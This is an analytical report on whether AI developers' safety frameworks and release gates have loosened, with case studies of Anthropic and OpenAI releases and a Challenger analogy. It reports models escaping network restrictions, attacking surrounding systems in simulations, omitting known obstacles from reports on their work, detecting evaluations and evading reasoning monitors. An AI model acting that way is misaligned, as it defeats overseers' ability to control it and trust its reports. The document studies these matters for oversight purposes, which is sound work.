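All these figures weight every commitment equally. The loosening of Anthropic's promise to pause training counts as one weakening, and so does Microsoft's longer gap between discussions. Meta's revision looks like a tightening in the table, but its eleven weakenings include a change to the central release rule. Meta's stated response to a "High" rating used to be "Do not release". It is now "Deploy with mitigations", provided that the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The change also tightens the rule in one respect, because Meta now requires strong evidence that the mitigations withstand attack.

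Zhu codes such mixed changes as weakened, which raises his share of weakenings. Without the 54 he flagged, the share is 70%, and if all of them counted as strengthenings, it would still be 58%. Relocated commitments matter less, because there were only eight and the share stays at 75% without them.

The count also omits seven revisions, six by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind. Zhu left out five of Anthropic's because the company had published redlines for them, which already show every change. Some of the omitted revisions loosened the policy and others tightened it. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard, and in version 3.2 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers. As a separate check, Zhu traced the omitted revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found 56 commitments retained, four weakened and one added.

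A Claude model made the first pass at coding the 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, in which he changed one code. He later re-examined 249 entries for which further runs of the model had produced different codes from his. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, and their agreement with him on the direction of change was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

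However, Zhu was the only person who coded the texts, and he had written the rules and held the hypothesis. Models from one family may also misread the texts in the same ways. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, although it is hard to see favouritism in a result that ranks it second for weakenings. The direction of change seems fairly secure, because overturning a ratio of three to one would take many errors, nearly all in the same direction.

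### Developers describe weakenings less clearly

Zhu also applied his disclosure test to each change. Microsoft's change was only partially announced, since its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", and OpenAI's footnote on modified models was a silent change, since the company's changelog leaves it out.

Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, and these eight revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts did not mention 118 of the changes (30%) at all. Another 134 (34%) were only partially announced, so a reader would learn that something in an area had changed but would have to find it in the text. If partial announcements also count as silence, 252 of the changes (64%) were silent.

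These rates depend on how changes are counted. They fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company's account fully identified any change in it. The original rates also exclude xAI's 88 changes, because the company published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting those changes as silent would raise the original rates to about 71% and 43%.

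Even long explanations left out many changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words but did not fully announce 58 of the 86 changes, including 27 it did not mention at all. On the strict reading, list-style changelogs left 61% of changes unannounced, compared with 70% for prose announcements, but with so few revisions the gap could be chance. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave less unannounced. The redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the two accompanying written summaries left two of them unannounced on the strict reading.

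Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers left weakenings out of their accounts only slightly more often than strengthenings, but they more often named the subject of a weakening without saying which way it had moved.

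This finding is less secure than the one about direction. Four of the eight revisions contained four strengthenings or fewer, so a single coding decision could shift the comparison a lot. The gap also depends on the distinction between full and partial announcement, where the coders disagreed most. Their agreement on it was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Re-examining the disputed entries cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%.

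Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide a change, and he has no comparison with other industries to show whether 64% is unusually high.

### Repeated ratings point the same way, with less precision

Another way to look for a trend is to rate successive versions of the frameworks against the same criteria. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, designed a method for this and used it to score twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies risks, how it decides what level is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who oversees the process.

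Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%. The scores measure distance from an ideal, so a low score does not mean a framework has become weaker. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause.

The evidence of change comes from xAI and Google DeepMind, the two developers that revised their frameworks while the team was scoring. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers certain material. Its scores for outside verification and information sharing fell. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 had vaguer thresholds than version 2.0, no longer named the councils that oversee decisions, and allowed the company to weigh its risks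 against those of competitors. Its scores for thresholds, monitoring and oversight fell.

Stelling and colleagues list only reductions for these two revisions, although version 3.0 also introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Zhu counted the changes in the same two revisions more fully and found 34 weakenings, 17 strengthenings and 15 additions. Both studies find more loosening than tightening in existing commitments, but the list of reductions alone would exaggerate the loosening.

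The SaferAI team also cautions that a company may simplify its public text while making its internal practice stricter, and that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is an adaptation or a retreat unless the company gives its reasons.

The longest series of ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asks a panel of experts to grade companies from A to F. The July 2026 edition carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the December 2025 edition so that readers could follow changes. Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower overall grade in July (OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai), three kept the same grade, and Meta rose from D to D+.

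Overall grades are a poor guide to release thresholds because they also cover topics such as watermarks, military contracts and whistleblower protection. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C even though its Preparedness Framework did not change between the two editions. Anthropic stayed at C+ despite removing its promise to pause. Panel members also choose how much weight to give each indicator, and one of the seven members was new, so a small change in a grade may reflect the graders as much as the company.

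The panel's written findings are more relevant. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, and that these four and xAI had published fuller frameworks. This matches Zhu's counts, in which developers loosened existing commitments while adding many new ones. But the institute's findings are only partly independent of the SaferAI assessment, because its section on frameworks used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and its own panel did only the scoring.

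### What the counts establish

When developers materially change an existing commitment, they loosen it about three times as often as they tighten it. This pattern holds for six of the seven developers that have revised their frameworks, and under every reasonable way of handling mixed and relocated changes. It is still unclear whether the frameworks as a whole have become more lenient, because that depends on how much the new commitments are worth.

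Only 129 of the 480 material changes concern when a threshold is crossed or what must follow, so the totals are weaker evidence about release gates than they appear. The largest single group, with 86 changes, concerns internal governance. The counts also can't distinguish erosion from correction, because fixing an overly strict rule is coded the same way as abandoning a sound one.

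## What happened at the gate when particular models were released?

A developer can apply the same framework text strictly to one model and leniently to the next. Comparing versions of the framework would not show this, but individual release decisions can. Developers explain these decisions in announcements and in system cards, the reports they publish with a new model on its abilities, risks and safeguards.

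### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy required ASL-3 safeguards before the release of any model that could substantially help someone obtain or make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, but had warned that a model in the near future might. It then began putting them in place ahead of time, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

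Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day of the release. Anthropic had no proof that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. This was a strict reading of the evidence, since doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if later tests cleared the model.

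The safeguards included classifiers, AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. In its 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it had developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. That is the company's own assessment, but it fits the order of events, since Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 requirement long before it had a model that might trigger it.

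Eight days before the release, Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders in the security half of the standard. Under the new version, 2.2, the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model for his own reasons.

Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic's security could have stopped such an employee, so they cannot tell whether Opus 4 would have failed the earlier standard. The timing is suspicious, because a company that already met the old standard had little need to change it a week before the launch. But Anthropic may have reached its view of insider theft earlier and wanted the text to match before the standard first applied. Its stated reason, that few employees could steal a model, does not depend on Opus 4's test results.

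Obsolete made a different criticism, that Opus 4 was released under ASL-3 without the early-warning tests for ASL-4 that Anthropic had promised in 2023. An Anthropic spokesperson first called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After Obsolete published its article, Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but said the detailed warning tests were still missing.

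Anthropic had dropped the deadline for those tests two months earlier, in version 2.1, so it did not break the policy then in force. The stronger complaint is about disclosure. Obsolete found that the main version history did not flag the removal, although a redline linked on the same page discussed it. The spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, and pointed out that the board must approve each change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure makes a hasty edit harder, but the board can still approve a more lenient rule.

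### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. To show that a model fell short of it, the company at first relied heavily on automated tests, in which a program scores the model's attempts at research tasks. As its models began to score too high for these tests to rule out that ability, Anthropic turned to surveys of its own staff and to judgement.

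After releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It had already said so in the system cards for that model and for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. It described the assessments it now needed as "more subjective than we would like".

An outsider who has the same automated test can rerun it to check the score, but has no comparable way to check a staff member's opinion. Staff who use the model every day may know its weaknesses better than a test designer does, so their answers are worth having. However, they work for the company that wants to release the model, and they have to imagine what an entry-level researcher's job involves. Two of them could watch a model fail at the same task and disagree about whether better tools would fix the problem.

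Anthropic did not want to rely on these assessments alone. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. These reports cover the danger that a model might undermine people's work. Anthropic published the first report under this promise for Opus 4.6. The policy at the time required an affirmative case about risk only once a model had crossed the research threshold, so by supplying part of that case early, Anthropic responded to uncertain evidence more strictly than the policy required.

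In the same month, however, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement for an affirmative case. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4.6 crossed the old threshold, but it had found this hard to rule out. It had treated the same kind of doubt about Opus 4's biological abilities as enough to trigger stronger safeguards. If it had treated the research evidence the same way, it would have been required to make the affirmative case at the time it changed the rule.

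### GPT-5.3-Codex and a dispute over wording

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cyberattack but would treat it as High anyway, so it could not release the model without safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards OpenAI listed included safety training, automated monitoring, access to advanced abilities for trusted users, and enforcement against misuse.

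OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, according to Fortune (2026). It argued that OpenAI had therefore broken both its own framework and California's AI safety law.

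OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are required only when a model has High cyberattack ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI clarified the rule in the report on the model whose release depended on it. The clarification may describe what its staff had meant all along, but outsiders have no earlier statement to check it against. OpenAI cautiously treated uncertain evidence as if the model had crossed the threshold, but then read ambiguous wording in the way that required less of the company.

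The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The collection is useful for finding such cases, but it doesn't show how often companies keep their commitments, because the group looks for violations.

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, some experts again doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Its new monitoring requirement applies whether or not a model has long-range autonomy, so that ambiguous phrase no longer determines whether monitoring is required.

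OpenAI's later tests led it to believe that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards for customers' use of its models but had not required them in its own research.

A numerical threshold avoids this kind of dispute, but it can be so loose that it rarely blocks a release. xAI's threshold was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a user pressures it. The rate could double from 20% to 40% between releases without breaching the threshold. Zhu found that xAI later removed the number from its framework.

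### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for cyberattack, with restrictions in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

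OpenAI ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, so the test could not measure the limit of its abilities, and OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

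Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Like Anthropic, the developer moved from automated scores to expert assessment when the scores stopped being informative. In this case, the company concluded from the assessment that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, and its guideline was to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. But it continued some training and evaluation of Astra that met its stricter security controls.

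Whether this satisfied the guideline depends on what counts as crossing the threshold. If "cannot rule out" is enough, the guideline applied from 7 August, but OpenAI did not set out its fuller standard for Critical safeguards until 1 September. OpenAI could answer that it had listed stricter controls on 7 August and that the continuing work complied with them. If only a firm finding counts, there was no gap, because OpenAI published the designation and the standard together.

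To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added system-level protections. In the company's tests of attempts to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. It also restricted the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later.

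OpenAI also tested whether Astra would exceed its authority without being asked to. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did. However, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, described Astra as highly aware of when it was being tested, sometimes without showing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so these results do not establish that Astra would never attack surrounding systems in actual use.

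OpenAI concluded that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It published the scores in its September announcement but did not state what scores Astra had needed.

### Would the 2023 rule have blocked Astra?

OpenAI's first framework set its release ceiling at "medium" and applied it to the risk that remained after mitigation. A model that started at Critical, two grades higher, could therefore pass if safeguards lowered its grade far enough, so the release of Astra, a Critical model, does not by itself show that the threshold was loosened.

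The argument that Astra would have passed relies on the 2023 method of repeating the capability tests with safeguards in place. The public version of Astra refuses most harmful requests, and OpenAI notes that its published results on finding and exploiting flaws come from a version with special access. The public version would therefore score lower on the same tests, perhaps low enough for a "medium".

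Such a score could, however, understate the risk from a determined attacker. The version for testers with access to Astra's advanced abilities would presumably keep a much higher grade, so OpenAI could release it under the 2023 rule only if vetting the testers counted as mitigation.

The public version therefore had a fair chance of passing the 2023 rule, and the special-access version had a much lower chance. But the public version might have passed only because of the flaws in the old method. Astra's release does not by itself show that OpenAI let through a model that its original rule would have stopped.

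### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back more work in the summer and autumn of 2026 than its framework required. The table lists the main cases and, for each, the cause that the company's statements best support.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
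| July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls | The Critical threshold |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both the incident and the threshold |
| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A second incident |
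| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's behaviour in testing |

The pause of 7 August is the clearest case of a rule written beforehand working as intended. OpenAI had published the Critical threshold before Astra existed, and it slowed development when its tests suggested that the model might have reached that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI could not have been responding to harm that Astra had already done.

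OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The Critical threshold explains the restrictions on Astra, but not why OpenAI now monitors training at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. The incident better explains these broader restrictions, because it showed that a model below the Critical level could do serious harm during testing.

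The new monitoring also shifts the burden of proof to those who would let a flagged activity continue. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI stopped training again after the second incident, in which a model in training got around network restrictions and reached the internet. The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. OpenAI later built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It runs on the shared computing system, so each research team does not have to build its own.

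OpenAI said that pausing its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. A company that cared only about speed would probably not have accepted that disadvantage. But the most sweeping pauses came after models had got past their restrictions, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI's gates work in advance. California sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

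In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a stop like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). InfoCom reported that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided to do so independently of any security incidents. Anthropic had by then removed its general promise to pause. The delay therefore shows that a developer may hold back without a written duty, although Anthropic could have ended it at any time.

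### GPT-6.1 Astra, its successor and the new reviews

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had already developed, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done.

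OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, from public release even though the company was competing closely with Anthropic. The framework already required OpenAI to minimise severe risks before releasing a model as capable as Astra, but it did not specify how reliably a model must stay within its authority. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made that behaviour a focus of its tests of the first Astra model. The incident therefore seems to have shaped the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

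OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Thezvi quotes the system card, in which OpenAI again reported a Critical rating for cyberattack. OpenAI also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, and it was the first model with that rating that the company had released externally. Thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting this "rather than dodging", but doubted that its monitoring and alignment checks would be enough in the most serious cases.

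The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as the original Astra on most tests of alignment, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted what the model would refuse.

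The omission of known obstacles is awkward because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it communicated poorly about its work. The newer model may still have done much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, since the card compares it with the original Astra instead. To tell whether the newer model met the original standard or OpenAI changed the standard, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and the score OpenAI required.

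The evasion results matter because OpenAI uses such monitors to detect and stop unauthorised actions. Thezvi thought monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts for now, but expected them to become less useful. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The release could therefore have followed stricter procedures than the original Astra's while still depending on a monitor that the model was better able to evade.

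OpenAI has begun to turn its responses to these events into standing rules. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The proposal moves a gate earlier because a model can do harm during training even if the company never releases it.

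In November, OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Internal use is a separate stage because staff may give a model access to the wider internet, company code and internal messages. In July, OpenAI had reported that during internal evaluation a new model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. The company said lessons from internal use could improve its tests and safeguards before more people got access.

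The July incident prompted much of this tightening, but a review that OpenAI adopts now sets a rule in advance for its next model. OpenAI may soon have to apply that rule to models that are harder to control. More than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions spoke to Axios in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than any on the market, and might never be released. OpenAI confirmed that its safety requirements could delay releases, but neither company announced a general halt. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk.

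## Why do release standards loosen?

AI developers seldom publish the arguments that precede a release. NASA had to hand over its records of such arguments after the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the crew. The records cover nearly a decade of decisions and show that NASA loosened its standard for launching flight by flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the criteria in NASA's pre-launch reviews "often develop a gradually decreasing strictness". Reviewers kept accepting the argument that the shuttle had flown with the same risk before and come back safely.

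### Past success read as proof of safety

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected gas to touch the rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986).

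| Date | What happened | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A pressure test shows the joint opening under load when it should close | Keeps the basic design |
| November 1981 | Gas burns 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Leaves it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | NASA accepts that the backup ring may not seal | Waives its rule requiring a backup |
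| February to March 1984 | More rings burn, and Thiokol calculates a worst case of 0.090 inches | Flies on, because a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas gets past main rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | Accepts the risk for the next flight |
| April to July 1985 | A main ring burns 0.171 inches deep and never seals, and gas damages the backup | Imposes a "launch constraint", then waives it for six flights in a row |
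| January 1986 | Challenger launches with its joints at about 31°F | |

NASA at first accepted no damage to the space shuttle's O-rings. By 1984 it accepted damage up to 0.090 inches deep, about 5% less than the depth of a cut in a ring that had still sealed in the laboratory. When a ring burned nearly twice as deep as the supposed maximum, NASA attributed the damage to a faulty leak check and kept flying.

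Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three", because the rings on the cold flight of January 1985 had burned through a third of their radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman objected that this misused the term. A bridge built to hold three times its expected load has a safety factor of three. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design allowed for no cracks. The rings were not supposed to burn either, so the damage showed that nobody understood the joint or could rule out damage three times as deep on the next flight.

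The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster, but NASA's managers could not have learned from that record whether their estimate of the risk or their engineers' was right. The managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and the working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 79% of the time. At 1 in 25, the rate at which earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, that would happen 38% of the time.

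They also overlooked evidence they had. On the night before the launch, they compared only the flights with damaged rings and saw no link to temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

An AI developer would make the same mistake if it treated earlier releases that did no known harm as proof that the next one is safe. The inference is even weaker for AI, because NASA could recover its boosters and measure the damage, while the misuse of a model may never be discovered. Near misses don't always lower standards, though. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

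### Loosening by following the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the Challenger case as an example of misconduct, but the records changed her mind, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). Actions that looked like rule-breaking to the commission had followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document recording an exception after an extra review, and the phrase "acceptable risk" appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle.

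Vaughan calls the pattern she found before Challenger's launch the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and set a numerical limit. When the next flight returned safely, the limit became a precedent. The engineers who opposed the launch had written the earlier analyses that found the damage acceptable.

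Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because, she argues, nobody at NASA thought they were gambling. She is persuasive about what most people believed, but their reasoning was still flawed, since a limit based on a poorly understood joint was unsound whoever signed it. Some of the commission's evidence fits her account less well. NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to a higher level, but the O-ring constraint apparently never reached it. A Thiokol engineer proposed closing the O-ring problem while it was still unsolved, explaining that "I was asked to do it."

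If Vaughan is right, checking whether a developer has followed its own framework will miss much of the loosening, because each release can comply with the rules in force at the time even as those rules become weaker.

### Schedules, money and self-assessment

NASA's budget had shrunk, and the agency needed frequent launches to secure its funding. Vaughan argues that managers and engineers came to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of their work. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. A booster sank if its parachute failed, which was expensive, whereas burned O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

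AI developers face a similar imbalance, because a delay loses revenue immediately, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and would fall largely on other people. There is little direct evidence that this imbalance has changed a release threshold. California's lawsuit against OpenAI contains only allegations, and the timing of Anthropic's change to its security standard before Claude Opus 4 is suggestive at most. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against such an effect.

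People who want to launch may also underestimate the risk. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the space shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. One project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, both imposed the launch constraint on the boosters and waived it each time. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch, according to *The Silent Safety Program* by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

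NASA created a new safety office after the Challenger disaster, but its local safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, counts this among the reasons why a similar loosening of standards ended in the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. NASA had grown used to foam striking the shuttle. Similarly, AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, run their own tests and interpret the results.

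### A release game

Competition can loosen standards even if every developer would prefer strict ones. Suppose that developers A and B each choose a strict or a loose standard for their next release. If they choose the same standard, they split the market and earn 5 each before any damage. A developer that loosens alone gets to market sooner and takes 3 from the other. Each loose release also risks an accident and a public backlash, which costs each developer 2. The third column of the table gives the results.

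| A's standard | B's standard | A and B earn, if loosening alone wins 3 | A and B earn, if loosening alone wins 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Loose | Strict | 6 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Strict | Loose | 0 and 6 | 0 and 4 |
| Loose | Loose | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If B is strict, A earns 5 by staying strict and 6 by loosening. If B is loose, A earns 0 by staying strict and 1 by loosening. A does better by loosening in either case, and so does B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 5 each by staying strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises because a developer can win 3 by loosening but loses only 2 from its own loose release. If a liability law raised that loss above 3, both would stay strict.

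In a single round, A gains nothing by observing B's choice, because A should loosen whatever B does. If the two expect to compete again, observation helps because A can promise to stay strict for as long as B does. B would then gain 1 in the round when it loosens and lose 4 in every later round, so it should stay strict if the chance of another round is at least one in five. The promise won't deter B if B can loosen without A noticing, or if B believes that a single release will decide the race.

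Even in a single round, a binding contract or law that penalizes loosening by more than 1 makes strictness the better choice for every developer it covers. If it covers only A, then A stays strict and earns 0, while B loosens and earns 6.

The last column changes one assumption, so that customers now distrust loose releases. A developer that loosens alone wins only 1, and its strict competitor still loses 3 because some wary customers give up on AI altogether. A now does best by matching B, and should stay strict as long as it thinks B is more likely to stay strict than to loosen. Observation is enough to keep both developers strict here, because neither has a reason to loosen when it can see that the other is strict. But doubt about each other's standards can be enough to lead both to loosen. OpenAI had this kind of doubt about its competitors when it paused training in 2026.

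Nobody has measured the real payoffs, and they probably differ between developers and between releases.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it did not want to be the only strict developer. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

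In the first version of the game, A does lose by being strict alone. But its restraint keeps one loose release off the market, so the damage to the two companies is 4 instead of 8. For A's pause to leave the world less safe, some effect outside the game has to outweigh that reduction. For instance, A's presence at the frontier might make B less dangerous because A's safety research or its influence over other companies depends on having the most capable models.

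Anthropic has some evidence that it influences other companies. It reports that some have adopted classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own, which is the kind of "race to the top" it hoped for when it wrote the policy. But they did so while Anthropic's promise to pause was still in force, so this evidence supports keeping the promise at least as well as it supports dropping it.

A harder objection is that every developer can make the same argument, since each may see itself as the careful one and its competitors as reckless. If they all continue for that reason, they end up in the bottom row of the table, even though each has acted consistently.

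Critics can also say that Anthropic needed only an exception for reckless competitors, like the one in its earlier policy. Anthropic could reply that a promise with such a large exception misleads people about what the company will do. The events of 2026 weaken Anthropic's case a little, since both it and OpenAI evidently thought they could tolerate a short pause. A pause of a year or more, which strong safeguards might require, could be harder to tolerate.

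Anthropic had also hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, the dangers would be plain and governments would help put in place safeguards that no company could achieve alone. By February 2026 it had concluded that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. In terms of the game, nobody was imposing the penalty. But Anthropic also notes that California, New York and the European Union had started to require safety frameworks.

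Vague thresholds made this worse. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It was unsure whether its own models had crossed them, so it had a weak case for persuading others to act.

A vague rule lets people under pressure choose the reading that suits them. At NASA, Mulloy thought a launch constraint obliged him to "address" the problem at the next review, and the commission's chairman asked whether that meant "think about it". A Thiokol engineer thought it meant that no launch could proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control, which could have grounded the shuttle. Vagueness does not loosen a standard by itself. When Anthropic was unsure about biological weapons, for example, it applied stronger safeguards.

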